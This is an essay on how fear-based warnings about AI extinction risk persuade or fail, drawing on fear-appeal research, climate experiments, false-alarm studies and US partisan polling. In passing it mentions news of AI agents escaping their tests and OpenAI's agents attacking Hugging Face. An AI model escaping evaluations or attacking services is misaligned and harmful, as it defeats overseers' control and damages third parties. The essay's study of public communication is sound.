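In her worked examples, people answer eight questions on a scale from 1 to 7. Two ask how likely the harm is to reach them, two how bad it would be, two whether the recommended response works, and two whether they could carry it out. A positive score predicts that someone will try to control the danger, and a negative score that they will try to control their fear.

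Suppose one reader sees a message about superintelligence that ends at "everyone may die". Another sees the same message with an extra paragraph. It asks her to phone her representative about a bill that would require outside safety tests before a company releases a powerful model, and explains that the bill is two votes short in committee. The numbers here are invented, and each rating is the sum of two answers.

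| Rating | Ends at "everyone may die" | Adds a credible action |
|---|---|---|
| How likely the harm is to reach me | 8 | 8 |
| How bad it would be | 13 | 13 |
| **Threat** | **21** | **21** |
| Whether the response would work | 3 | 10 |
| Whether I could carry it out | 4 | 13 |
| **Efficacy** | **7** | **23** |
| **Score** | **−14** | **+2** |

Both readers feel equally threatened, but the model predicts that the first will avoid the subject and the second will phone. A third reader might see the longer message and think that phoning is easy but pointless. She rates her ability to phone at 13 but the call's likely effectiveness at only 4, so her efficacy is 17 and her score is −4. The model predicts that she, like the first reader, will avoid the subject, even though she knows what to do.

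The score is a rough tool. Witte tested it on 40 students and then on 146, all of whom had read a message about AIDS, and she called the results preliminary. In the smaller study, students with positive scores had more favourable attitudes towards condoms, but the difference in their intentions to use them could have been due to chance. In both studies, she also standardised the totals by measuring each person against the sample average, so roughly half of any audience will score below zero, however hopeful or desperate the audience is as a whole.

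The raw version in the table avoids that problem, but it assumes that one point of efficacy cancels exactly one point of threat, which is a guess. It can also give a high score to someone who isn't worried at all. A person who rates the threat at 6 and efficacy at 12 scores +6, well above the reader with the credible action, although the model predicts that this person will do nothing. Looking at the two totals separately is safer.

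Witte's practical advice still holds despite these problems. She recommends that when an audience is already frightened and avoiding the subject, the next message should focus on efficacy. Most Americans already tell pollsters that they are concerned about AI's threat to human survival. Concern is not the same as fear, but advocates may gain more from explaining what would reduce the danger than from describing it again.

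### What the experiments found

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) is a meta-analysis, meaning it statistically combines many studies into one estimate. It covered 127 articles with 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Each study compared a frightening message with a milder message, a neutral one or none at all, and measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour.

Frightening messages worked on average, with an effect of 0.29 standard deviations. If the responses follow a bell curve, the typical person who saw the more frightening message ended up closer to the recommended position than about 61 per cent of the comparison group. The effect is modest but could still be useful to a campaign that reached millions of people.

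Tannenbaum and colleagues tested whether fear appeals without an efficacy statement backfire or just work less well. The results fitted the second, weaker claim. Messages with an efficacy statement had an average effect of 0.43, and messages without one still had an effect of 0.21. The researchers also looked at many other features of messages and audiences and found no condition in which fear appeals backfired.

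Only 21 samples allowed a comparison between very frightening and moderately frightening messages, and the difference in effect was close to zero. Beyond a certain point, extra fear neither helped nor hurt, which is some evidence against a tipping point where more fear makes a message less effective. Fear appeals also had about twice the effect when they recommended a one-time action (0.43) as when they recommended something people had to keep doing (0.21). An advocate might take that as a reason to ask for one phone call instead of years of campaigning.

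These averages combine widely varying results, and some studies found that fear had the opposite of the intended effect. Many of the comparison groups read a milder warning, so the meta-analysis often measures the effect of extra fear rather than the difference between a warning and no warning.

*Ignoring theory and misinterpreting evidence* (Kok, Peters and colleagues, 2018) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It argued that the evidence does not support positive effects of fear appeals, and that people with low efficacy react defensively. It also argued that a proper test has to vary threat and efficacy separately, assign people at random and measure what they do, since people often fail to do what they intend. *Threatening communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013) found only six experiments that met that standard. In these, threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high,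 with an effect size of 0.31.

Much of the disagreement is about what a message without an efficacy statement can test. A smoker who reads a frightening leaflet with no advice in it may already believe that she could quit and that quitting would help. If the leaflet works on her, it shows that fear can persuade someone who feels capable, but it is little evidence about someone who feels helpless. Tannenbaum and colleagues also compared studies that included efficacy statements with different studies that left them out, and the two sets could differ in other ways. However, they got similar results when they analysed behaviour separately, which weakens the complaint that fear appeals change only what people say.

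The six experiments come closer to testing helplessness directly, but there are only six of them. Threat had no effect when efficacy was low, so they are better evidence that fear fails than that it backfires. Both camps accept that frightening people who feel unable to act achieves little unless something makes them feel more able. A warning that leaves out the remedy will therefore probably lose much of its effect, but the experiments give little reason to expect it to make people less cautious.

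Response efficacy and self-efficacy may not matter equally. *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022), a meta-analysis of 158 comparisons with 19,736 participants, separated the two and looked only at intentions and behaviour. Fear appeals worked better when people were told that the recommended response was effective. Telling people that they could carry it out made no difference, and surprisingly, neither did telling them that the response was ineffective.

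This distinction is useful for AI because hardly anyone needs help making a phone call. The third reader in the example doubted that her call would matter, and step-by-step instructions for reaching her representative would not have addressed that doubt. Advocates would do better to give her evidence that such calls have worked.

### From personal risks to shared ones

People can protect themselves from sunburn by wearing sunscreen, but nobody can take a private precaution against superintelligence. One person's action, such as writing a letter, barely changes the chance that a law passes, and a law that passes protects people who did nothing as much as those who helped. To feel effective, people therefore have to believe that enough others will join in and that the government would then do something useful. But someone convinced that plenty of others are joining in may decide that her help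 isn't needed.

The meta-analyses contain only a little evidence on this. Tannenbaum and colleagues found an average effect of 0.31 in 43 samples where the message was not about health, almost the same as for health messages. In 13 samples on the environment and society, the average was 0.24. These results are mildly encouraging, but a message about the environment can still recommend something people do alone, such as saving electricity at home. Well over half of all samples consisted of university students, who may not respond like a country's voters.

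Covid was a shared risk, though each person could also reduce their own. *Are Fear Campaigns Effective for Increasing Adherence to COVID-Related Mitigation Measures?* compared a more threatening article with a less threatening one. The more threatening article made people feel slightly more threatened but did not strengthen their intentions to follow the measures, which averaged 58.0 in one group and 58.1 in the other. The researchers also tried to vary efficacy, but their text only made people feel more capable and did not change their belief that the measures worked. So the experiment could not show whether fear would have strengthened intentions if people had also become more confident in the measures, the kind of efficacy that Bigsby and Albarracín found important.

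Another difficulty is that Witte's model counts some political action as avoidance. She suggests that when people dread a hazard and feel they don't understand it, as with radioactive waste and nuclear accidents, they feel highly threatened and barely able to do anything about it. AI would probably be another such hazard. According to Witte, someone who lives next to a reactor may control their fear by denying the risk, ignoring the reactor or protesting angrily.

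A risk manager who wants calm neighbours may well see an angry protest as a failure, but a group like PauseAI wants such protests. If a protest gets a reactor closed, the protesters have controlled the danger. When a risk is shared, a researcher who counts anger as rejection of the message could therefore record a successful campaign as a failed one. Researchers need to measure anger at the people who cause a danger separately from anger at the people who warn about it.

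Witte cites one survey that fits the case of a shared risk well. After the Chernobyl accident, pollsters asked people near two French nuclear power stations what information they wanted. On average, 11 per cent wanted to know about the risk of an accident, 40 per cent how the authorities would protect the public if one happened, and 43 per cent about preventing accidents and about the effects of radiation. Residents can't prevent a meltdown themselves, so many of them were asking whether somebody else could. An equivalent warning about AI would explain what a regulator could do and why it might work, as well as what the reader should do.

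### Gloomy messages in 63 countries

Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested a gloomy message about a shared danger. They gave each of 59,440 people in 63 countries one of eleven treatments or, in the control group, a passage of literature. One treatment used "doom and gloom" material about the consequences of climate change. Another was about effective collective action, and in a third, people wrote a letter for a child to read in the future.

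Participants then rated their belief in climate change and their support for policies such as carbon taxes. They also said whether they would share a fact about food and carbon emissions on social media. Finally, they could choose to do a tedious task that paid for one real tree per completed page, up to eight pages. The task was finding numbers with an even first digit and an odd second digit.

The gloomy material increased willingness to share by 12.1 per cent over the control group, the most of the eleven treatments. It also reduced the number of trees people planted. Among people whose initial belief in climate change was low or moderate, it lowered support for climate policy, so for them the message backfired in the strict sense. A campaigner who measured only sharing would have missed both of these effects.

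People who had just read about an enormous catastrophe may have planted fewer trees because they felt that planting a few was futile. Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest this explanation but did not test it. Another possibility is that participants ran out of patience, since the treatments that reduced tree planting also took the longest and came before the tree-planting task. When the researchers adjusted for time, some treatments still reduced planting, while five others now appeared to increase it. About half of all participants completed all eight pages of the task, which also limited how much any treatment could improve on the control group.

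People who were willing to share a fact planted more trees in every group, which suggests that agreeing to share didn't make them feel they had done enough. This isn't conclusive, because people who care about the climate tend to do more of both.

The experiment is good evidence that the same message can move sharing and effort in opposite directions. It is weaker evidence about political action, because someone who concludes that only governments can stop climate change might sensibly vote differently instead of planting trees. The collective action treatment, which comes closest to an efficacy message for a shared risk, increased support for climate policy, mainly among people who already believed in climate change at least somewhat. But the increase was smaller than the letter's 2.6 per cent, and the treatment did not increase tree planting even after the adjustment for time.

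Campaigners should also be modest about their ability to guess what will work. In a linked study, behavioural scientists tried to predict the American results. They predicted the effects on beliefs and policy support better than the general public did, but neither group could accurately predict the effects on tree planting. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* reports a later tournament, in which feedback on people's own carbon footprints failed to change their behaviour. The oil company BP first developed this kind of feedback, and environmental agencies widely recommend it. Telling people about their own small share of a huge problem gives them something to do, but may not persuade them that it would help.

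### Why people who accept a warning do nothing

People can accept a warning and still not act on it. This complacency can come from helplessness, fatigue, too many other worries, or trust that somebody else is dealing with the danger.

Helplessness is the best supported of these explanations. The meta-analyses consistently find that fear achieves more when people believe in the remedy, and in the six experiments that varied both fear and efficacy, fear had no effect when efficacy was low. However, most of this evidence comes from health, and helplessness is only a suggested cause in the climate experiment. A researcher could test this explanation for AI by giving everyone the same warning, telling a random half about a case in which public pressure changed a company's behaviour, and counting how many people in each half contact a legislator.

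Fatigue is harder to judge because people can tire of a warning either from hearing it too often or from seeing nothing happen afterward. In the United States, tornadoes kill more people in areas where a larger share of earlier warnings were false alarms. This is fairly good evidence that false alarms do damage, but it does not show that repetition alone does. Warnings about AI since 2023 have mostly concerned a danger that may still lie ahead, so they are not yet false alarms, although someone who has been waiting for that danger since 1984 might understandably see them that way.

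Polls show no clear sign of fatigue about AI either. Americans were more concerned in mid-2026, after more than three years of prominent warnings, than they had been in 2021. But polls of concern don't measure whether people still read articles about AI, so people could be both worried and bored with the subject. The effect of a single message can last for weeks. In Tannenbaum and colleagues' data, fear appeals still had an effect in studies that measured the outcome more than two weeks later, though few studies waited that long and none repeated the same warning every few months for years.

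Concern about one danger does not seem to drain much concern from others, contrary to the theory psychologists call the finite pool of worry. If the theory were right, AI would have to compete with war and rent for people's concern, and a new war could undo years of campaigning. Covid provided a good test. A survey of 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020 found little sign that the pandemic had reduced their concern about climate change. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines about extinction also mostly left concern about AI's present harms intact. Attention may be more limited than worry, however. Someone can remain just as concerned about AI during a war and still not think about it for months, and a legislator who gets no letters during those months will not know that the concern remains.

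People who trust experts or companies to handle the danger may accept everything in a warning and still feel no need to act. Surveys about other technologies have found that people who trust the authorities in charge tend to rate the risks lower, especially when they know little about the technology. This is a correlation, and people who were never worried may find it easier to trust. The finding is also about how large people think a risk is, so it is only indirect evidence that trust stops people who already think the risk is large from acting.

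Trust could matter more for AI than for most dangers, because the companies that build it also issue many of the warnings. In a September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei warned that AI agents might soon take over the internet and promised outside checks on Anthropic's safety practices. Some readers might have concluded that the situation was desperate, and others that someone sensible was dealing with it.

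This complicates the advice about efficacy. Someone who feels helpless needs to hear that safety testing works, but the same message may make someone who trusts the companies less concerned. Advocates could try to avoid this by saying that testing would work but that no law in the reader's country requires it yet, if that is true. The reader would then have reason to believe both that a remedy exists and that it won't be adopted without public pressure.

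### Do reminders of death make people reject the message?

Trippenbach and colleagues, who recommend campaigning on jobs and children instead of extinction, give another reason to expect avoidance. Terror management theory holds that awareness of death causes deep anxiety, and that people defend themselves by clinging to their self-esteem and their view of the world. If so, a slogan like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" would catch people's attention, but most would dismiss it. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people already working on AI safety are unusual in being able to engage with such messages, and that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of doing so.

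That is a strong claim, and the studies they cite for it concern subjects such as advertising and conversations about cancer, not AI. There is also reason to doubt the theory itself. In a well-known experiment from 1994, Jeff Greenberg and colleagues asked American students to write about their own death or about something else, and then to read one essay that praised the United States and one that criticised it. Those who had written about death showed a stronger preference for the author who praised their country, apparently because they were defending their view of the world. Many Labs 4, in which 21 laboratories repeated the experiment with 2,220 participants, could not reproduce the result, with or without the original authors' help.

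The failed replication weakens the Seismic argument because defending their worldview is supposed to be what makes people reject talk of extinction. It does not refute the whole theory, which rests on many other experiments. Even a successful replication would have given the argument only modest support, because liking a patriotic essay is very different from dismissing a warning about AI.

Tannenbaum and colleagues' meta-analysis offers a more direct test, since 89 of its 248 samples involved messages that mentioned death. The theory predicts that such messages should work better after a delay, once people's first urge to push the thought away has passed. When studies measured the outcome on the same day, messages that mentioned death had an average effect of 0.16, against 0.34 for messages that did not. After more than two weeks, the effect of messages that mentioned death was 0.35. Tannenbaum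 and colleagues concluded that the prediction had failed. The results look a little like the predicted pattern, but the margins of error overlapped. The average effect of these messages was positive at every delay, so people did not generally reject them for mentioning death.

Most of those messages were about the reader's own death from something familiar, such as smoking, and messages about everyone's death could work differently. The headline experiments are more relevant here. Hoes and Gilardi's extinction headlines left readers slightly more convinced of the danger, whereas the Seismic argument implies they would dismiss it. In Seismic's own test, messages about weapons of mass destruction also brought death to mind, yet they did much better than messages about extinction.

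Trippenbach and colleagues offer two other explanations for the weakness of extinction messages, neither of which depends on terror management theory. People tend to underestimate exponential growth, even when they know about that tendency, so a forecast in which AI helps to build better AI can sound absurd. People also engage more easily with dangers they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover. In both explanations, the difficulty comes at the start of Witte's sequence, where people decide whether the threat is real and whether it concerns them. If these explanations are right, someone who dismisses a message about extinction may never have been frightened, rather than be avoiding her fear. In that case, she needs a more believable account of the danger before any remedy will interest her.

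## How warnings about AI divide the public by party

People can also reject a warning because of who else believes it. A Republican who keeps hearing Democrats warn about AI may decide that fear of AI is a Democratic cause and stop listening. This differs from what psychologists call the "backfire effect", in which someone reads evidence against a belief and then holds the belief more firmly. Advocates would have reason to stop giving doubters evidence if the backfire effect were common. If the problem is party loyalty, they can keep using the same evidence, but it matters who presents it.

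### Does evidence harden the people it contradicts?

The political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler made the backfire effect famous with *When Corrections Fail* (2010). In 2005 they gave American students a news article about a speech in which President George W. Bush defended the invasion of Iraq. Some students' copies also described an official report that Iraq had no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction when the war began. Conservatives who read this correction were more likely to believe that Iraq had had the weapons than conservatives who did not read it.

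The sample was small. When Nyhan and Reifler repeated the Iraq experiment the next year with different wording, the correction did not backfire among conservatives as a whole, although one about tax cuts did.

Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then tested for the effect on a much larger scale in *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019). They ran five experiments with more than 10,100 people and 52 political issues, chosen because people might be expected to resist the facts. None of the corrections backfired. On average, people moved towards the facts even when the facts embarrassed politicians on their own side. Nyhan himself wrote in 2021 that the backfire effect does not explain why false beliefs last. He thought it more likely that corrections wear off while politicians and the media keep repeating the false claim.

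These experiments tested corrections, which give people a fact they could check, whereas a warning about AI asks them to accept a forecast and often a law as well. The gloomy climate material that Vlasceanu and colleagues tested did lower support for climate policy among people who already doubted climate change, so a warning can sometimes backfire. But an advocate who fails to persuade conservatives should not assume that the argument has hardened their views, because those views may not have changed.

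### How climate change became a party issue

A party cue is a signal from a politician or party about which side of an issue its supporters belong on. Following cues saves effort, since hardly anyone has time to read a bill about testing AI models. But cues can also outweigh a bill's contents in people's judgment. For *Party over Policy* (2003), the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen described welfare programmes to American students. Liberal students supported a harsh programme if they heard that Democrats backed it, and conservative students supported a generous one if they heard that Republicans did.

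Climate change is the example that worries AI advocates most. In the late 1990s, nearly half of each party's supporters told the polling firm Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats said so, but only about two-fifths of Republicans, as the sociologists Riley Dunlap and Aaron McCright showed in *A Widening Gap* (2008). Most of that gap opened because Democrats became more convinced. Agreement among Republicans fell more after 2008 than before, to around three in ten by 2010.

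Deborah Lynn Guber also used Gallup's surveys in *A Cooling Climate for Change?* (2013). She found that global warming divided the parties more than other environmental problems did, so Republicans' weaker support for environmental causes in general cannot fully explain the divide.

In *Party Cues in the News* (2021), Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula suggest that some Republican voters may have come to doubt climate science in reaction to Democrats' messages about it. This adds to the usual explanation, which is that Republican politicians and the fossil fuel industry taught them to doubt it. Merkley and Stecula analysed decades of American news coverage and found that messages about climate change from Democrats were more common and more consistent than messages from Republicans. Republican scepticism tended to rise after Democratic messages became more prominent, and a survey experiment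 supported the same interpretation.

However, other causes could also explain the timing. Democrats probably talk most about the climate when a bill is before Congress, which is also when its opponents spend the most to fight it.

*AI scares and changing public beliefs*, a forum post written soon after Microsoft's Bing chatbot alarmed its first users in 2023, used Guber's data to warn AI safety advocates about the same outcome. Its author blamed the split over climate on motivated reasoning, the tendency to reason toward the conclusions one wants, combined with the social rewards of agreeing with one's friends, and doubted that the backfire effect had caused it. The author saw an opportunity with AI because most people did not yet hold strong beliefs about it, and the beliefs they held did not follow party lines.

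That was a fair description of 2023. There are also reasons to expect the politics of AI to develop differently from the politics of climate change. The heads of the AI industry have issued some of the loudest warnings about AI, while oil executives never did the same about carbon. Conservatives have their own reasons to distrust a technology that talks to children and replaces workers. But slowing AI means regulating business and perhaps signing treaties, both of which divided the parties over climate.

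### What the polls show by party and ideology

YouGov has asked Americans how concerned they are that AI will cause the end of the human race. In 2023, 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned. In 2026, 61 per cent of liberals and 44 per cent of conservatives were. Conservatives had been three points more worried than liberals, and liberals are now 17 points more worried than conservatives:

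change in gap = change among liberals − change among conservatives = 19 − (−1) = 20 points

Liberals account for 19 of the 20 points. The one-point fall among conservatives is far too small to distinguish from chance, so this is polarisation without backfire in the strict sense. But news of AI agents escaping their tests may have worried some conservatives, while others lost interest because the people sounding the alarm were liberals. Two polls three years apart would look the same whether these shifts cancelled out or nobody changed their mind.

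Other polls help to show when the split appeared. The table gives the results on the left and right for the most comparable questions.

| Poll | Question | Left | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 2023 | Concerned that AI will end humanity | 42% of liberals | 45% of conservatives | −3 |
| YouGov, 31 March–2 April 2026 | Concerned that AI will end humanity | 52% of Democrats | 48% of Republicans | +4 |
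| YouGov, published by 15 September 2026 | Concerned that AI will end humanity | 61% of liberals | 44% of conservatives | +17 |
| YouGov, 18–21 September 2026 | Risks of AI are very serious | 53% of Democrats | 29% of Republicans | +24 |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September 2026 | AI is developing too fast | about 75% of Democrats | about 50% of Republicans | about +25 |

The rows do not form a single series, so the gap may not have widened as steadily as it appears to. Liberals are a narrower group than Democrats, many of whom call themselves moderate, so a poll that compares ideologies will often show a wider gap than one that compares parties. The fourth row counts only people who chose the strongest answer. If many Republicans called the risks somewhat serious, the parties would be less than 24 points apart on whether there is a serious risk at all.

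The spring figure is also uncertain because the party groups were small. YouGov (2026) interviewed 362 Democrats and 309 Republicans that April. Scaling up the poll's overall margin of error of 3.8 points gives margins of about 6.6 points for the Democrats, 7.2 for the Republicans and nearly 10 for the gap between them. The true gap could therefore have been anywhere from 14 points to about 6 points in the opposite direction.

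Still, several other polls from before the summer of 2026 found little or no division. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that studies reasoning and decision-making, found that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on Americans' overall concern about AI, though conservatives were slightly less worried about inequality and discrimination. The longer write-up by Travis M. dates the data to October 2025 and lists 16 concerns, so an overall score could hide a split over extinction. The Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* reported similar levels of everyday concern in both parties but a difference over regulation. A YouGov survey in early 2026 did find a gap, with 46 per cent of Democrats and 37 per cent of Republicans concerned that a technology would end the human race, but the question was not specifically about AI.

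### Could the September warnings have caused the split?

YouGov had published the 61 and 44 per cent figures by 15 September 2026, one week after Coxon posted his warning. The warnings had no part in the split if YouGov finished its interviews before 8 September. If the interviews ran later, the warnings could have added to the split, but people would have had at most a week to change their minds.

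The rise among liberals may nonetheless be recent. In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults about AI ending the human race, and 46 per cent were concerned. Three years later, 45 per cent were. Liberals make up roughly a quarter of American adults, so a 19-point rise among them would have raised the national figure by four or five points if concern among everyone else had not changed. Instead it fell by one point, with a margin of error of about four on the change, so the whole rise is unlikely to have happened by April 2026.

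Moderates might have become less worried in the meantime, which would have hidden an earlier rise among liberals. If they didn't, much of the increase probably came between April and early September, when Anthropic called for companies to slow down and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Warnings from people like Coxon may have contributed, but so did events, and the polls cannot separate their effects.

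The two late September polls came after the warnings and after President Trump had called the danger a hoax. Their results could reflect both, but neither poll has earlier results by party for comparison, so they don't show that the events of September widened the divide between the parties.

### How concern can rise while a law becomes harder to pass

With liberals and conservatives weighted equally, average concern in the YouGov figures rose nine points, from 43.5 to 52.5 per cent. Campaigners could reasonably welcome that rise, but most bills need support from both parties, because ending debate in the US Senate usually takes 60 of 100 votes and one party rarely has that many seats.

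Suppose each party has 50 senators, and few voters have heard of a bill on AI testing that needs 60 votes to pass. Senators can vote as they like, and 32 from each party support it, for a total of 64. Then one party's voters become alarmed, its leaders take up the issue, and support among its senators rises to 47. The other party's voters are no less worried than before, but they now see the bill as their opponents' work, and a senator who votes for it risks a challenge from someone more loyal to the party. Support among that party's senators falls to 11. The bill now has 58 votes and fails, even though the public is more worried than it was. These numbers are invented, but the mechanism requires only that voters punish senators for siding with the other party.

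Polarisation can also help a law to pass. A party whose voters care deeply about AI might make it a priority and act alone when it has the votes. Democrats did this with the climate in 2022, when they passed the Inflation Reduction Act without any Republican votes, but Republicans cut back many of its clean-energy tax credits in 2025. For people who expect the most dangerous AI systems to arrive some years from now, a law that may not survive a change of government is worth much less than one both parties would defend.

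### Where the parties still agree

Republicans and Democrats disagree more about how much to fear AI than about what to do about it. In Quinnipiac University's September poll, 86 per cent of Americans supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, and 9 per cent opposed it. Support that high limits how far the parties could differ. If Republicans were 30 per cent of the sample, and everyone who did not express support was a Republican, 53 per cent of Republicans would still have supported the standards.

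Most Democrats and most Republicans also want the government to keep AI under human control and protect workers, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), which describes the AP-NORC poll. But Republicans care more about economic growth and competition with China, while Democrats care more about limiting environmental harm. So a bill that slowed American companies without binding Chinese ones would probably divide the parties more than their answers to a general question about safety standards suggest.

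Republican voters do not always follow their leaders on AI either. The Institute for Family Studies (2026), a research group popular with conservatives, surveyed voters three times in 2025 and found that those in both parties overwhelmingly opposed stopping states from passing their own AI laws. The Trump administration wanted such a block, and issued an order against state laws that December. The institute has argued for AI safeguards, so its choice of questions may have favoured that result. But in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, which suggests that Republican senators also saw little to gain from supporting the ban.

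Voters don't clearly see AI as either party's issue. When Fox News (2026) asked registered voters in April which party would handle AI better, 51 per cent chose the Democrats and 46 per cent the Republicans, a difference within the margin of error. Among Republicans, 13 per cent chose the Democrats. An NBC News poll that The Washington Times (2026) described in March found that voters trusted neither party to handle AI adequately. AP-NORC's poll in late September, after Trump's posts, still found that few Americans thought either party had an advantage, although 67 per cent disapproved of his handling of AI. Party cues are weaker when people don't know which party an issue belongs to, so there may be time to prevent a split like the one over climate change.

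### Other explanations for the divide

Trump is the most obvious possible cause of the 17-point gap, since his supporters look to him for cues on almost everything. His posts about an AI hoax cannot explain it, because he began them on 14 September, at most a day before YouGov published its figures. But his earlier opposition to regulation might have stopped conservatives from becoming more worried along with everyone else. It might also have worried liberals, who could reasonably find a dangerous technology more frightening when a president they distrust is in charge of it. That second explanation would fit the polls well, because the change in opinion was among liberals.

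If the British left has also become much more worried about AI than the British right, Trump is probably not the main cause of the party divide in the US.

His posts may matter more in the future. He called the danger a hoax, and on the same day Dragu (2026), in *Is the AI Doomer Wave a Genuine Alarm*, asked readers of the right-wing magazine *The New American* whether the warnings were an excuse for global control. Conservatives who had never thought about AI safety could now first encounter it as a story about elites seeking power, which would make them suspicious of the international agreements that many advocates want.

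Democratic politicians could have an effect like the one Merkley and Stecula describe. Two Democratic state legislators led the push for AI safety bills, Scott Wiener in California and Alex Bores in New York. Republicans' worry had not fallen by mid-September, as it should have if they were reacting against such sponsors. Most voters have probably never heard of either man. Republican senators have also backed safeguards. Josh Hawley and a Democrat proposed federal testing of advanced AI in 2025, and Ted Cruz called for guardrails the day after Coxon's warning.

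The timing better supports distrust of technology companies as an explanation. In the annual Axios Harris poll of company reputations, OpenAI scored one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher by May 2026 (Axios, 2026). The gaps for Nvidia, Meta and X also widened. The parties had therefore begun to divide over these companies before the summer's incidents and the September warnings. A liberal who has come to see OpenAI as an ally of the administration may worry more about everything it builds, including AI that could cause human extinction.

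This explanation leaves a puzzle, though, because liberals seem more willing than conservatives to believe the companies' own warnings. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which liberals found warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei fairly convincing and conservatives did not. Liberals may distrust these men in general but believe them when they admit their own product is dangerous, since the admission seems to go against their interests. Conservatives might reject the same warning because they suspect the companies want rules that protect them from competitors. Engagious does not report its participants' reasons, so both explanations are guesses.

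### What might slow the split

The Engagious focus groups do offer a lead. Engagious tested scripts with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women in two rounds, in July and August 2026. Participants turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt about each part. The July script relied on the three executives to show that catastrophe was plausible. By August, the details of the Hugging Face attack had come out, and Engagious used a simple account of it instead. Most participants had not heard of the attack, and many were horrified. Dangers that had sounded like conjecture in July now seemed real to them.

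To accept a warning based on an incident, conservatives have to trust the facts of a case instead of a technology executive's opinion. That could explain why it worked better, but Engagious also changed other parts of the script. In the August version, it acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction and replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that it is dehumanising. Engagious had no control group, and its groups were far too small to estimate how much opinion shifted. Researchers could test the idea properly by randomly giving half of a large sample the executives' warning and the other half the incident.

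Engagious also found that participants supported its six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies included government tests of AI systems, mandatory incident reports and a switch to shut a system down in a crisis. Conservatives responded better to these specific measures than to "more regulation", because they mistrust bureaucracy. Some conservative men feared that China would ignore any limits the United States accepted, but most of those men supported a binding international agreement. An advocate who wants a particular law may therefore be able to win conservatives' support by describing the measure precisely and explaining how it would apply to China, without making them as frightened as liberals are.

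Advocates have also looked for conservative and religious messengers. In May 2025 the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez wrote to Trump about the dangers of AI. That October, the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck joined prominent Democrats in signing a public call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. A conservative who hears the warning from Beck has less reason to see it as a Democratic cause.

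The best evidence for this approach comes from climate change. In *Shifting Republican views on climate change through targeted advertising* (2021), Matthew Goldberg and colleagues tested a month of online videos in two competitive congressional districts. The speakers were people conservatives might trust, such as an evangelical scientist and a retired Air Force general. Republicans in those districts became several percentage points more likely to accept that climate change is happening and harmful. The effect was modest but encouraging, given how long Americans had been divided over the climate. It may not last long after the videos stop, though, because people hear competing cues every day.

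The result may not carry over to AI. Engagious used only executives as messengers, so its groups don't show how a pastor or a Republican senator would have done. In Clearer Thinking's survey, only two characteristics, being spiritual and being female, were noticeably linked to concern about AI, and both links were very modest. Religious messengers might reach people whom technical experts do not, or mostly people who are already worried.

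A disrespectful or overconfident warning can fail no matter who delivers it. *AI scares and changing public beliefs* argues that audiences notice when a speaker thinks they are stupid, and that a speaker who claims doom is nearly certain gives them an easy excuse to dismiss him as crazy. The post bases this advice on experience rather than an experiment.

An experiment on messengers would be fairly simple to run. Researchers could attribute the same warning to a Republican senator, a Democratic senator, a pastor or nobody in particular, and then measure concern and support for a specific law. They would need to report the results separately for each party, because a messenger who made Republicans five points more worried and Democrats five points less worried would narrow the gap without raising overall concern.

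## How warnings lose credibility or promote the technology

A messenger whom both parties trust can still lose that trust if the disaster she warns of doesn't come. After false alarms, people become less likely to believe the next warning or act on it, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. Warnings of extinction are especially vulnerable because apocalyptic forecasts are "observed only in their failure", as Rode and Fischbeck put it in *Apocalypse now?* (2021), a review of forecasts of climate catastrophe. If a prediction of human extinction comes true, nobody will be left to confirm it, and until then each year without a catastrophe seems to count against the person who made it.

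### How much false alarms matter

In laboratory experiments in the 1980s, the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz threatened people with painful shocks and then called the shocks off. Each false alarm reduced their trust in the warnings, according to Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*. The article also describes Carnation, a town of about 2,000 people below a dam in Washington State, where the warning siren went off by mistake eight times in four years. The first time, in July 2020, fleeing residents jammed the road out of town. The mayor later complained that "nobody's coming up" to the evacuation site after an alarm.

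Most of the evidence from real disasters concerns tornadoes in the United States, because about three-quarters of tornado warnings there are false alarms. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different shares of false alarms. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 per cent and injuries by 14 to 32 per cent. These effects are large, but casualties are only an indirect sign that people ignored a warning.

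Surveys that asked people what they did are less consistent. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take shelter, but the correlations were weak and the researchers urged caution. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), a survey of more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern states, found that a county's actual record of false alarms did not predict whether people protected themselves.

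Two studies of flood warnings in Japan also differ in their findings on false alarms. *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings* reports that people in Kyushu who thought false alarms were common were less likely to evacuate. *Causal effects of perceived false alarm ratio on flood protective actions* found that this perception had no significant effect on what people in Chiba did to protect themselves during a storm in 2023.

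People may not notice most false alarms. Nearly two-thirds of the people Trainor and colleagues interviewed rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 out of 10, although in most areas more than half of the warnings were false. It is hard to see how unnoticed false alarms could make people distrustful. Perhaps people copy neighbours who did notice, or areas with many false alarms differ in some way that nobody measured.

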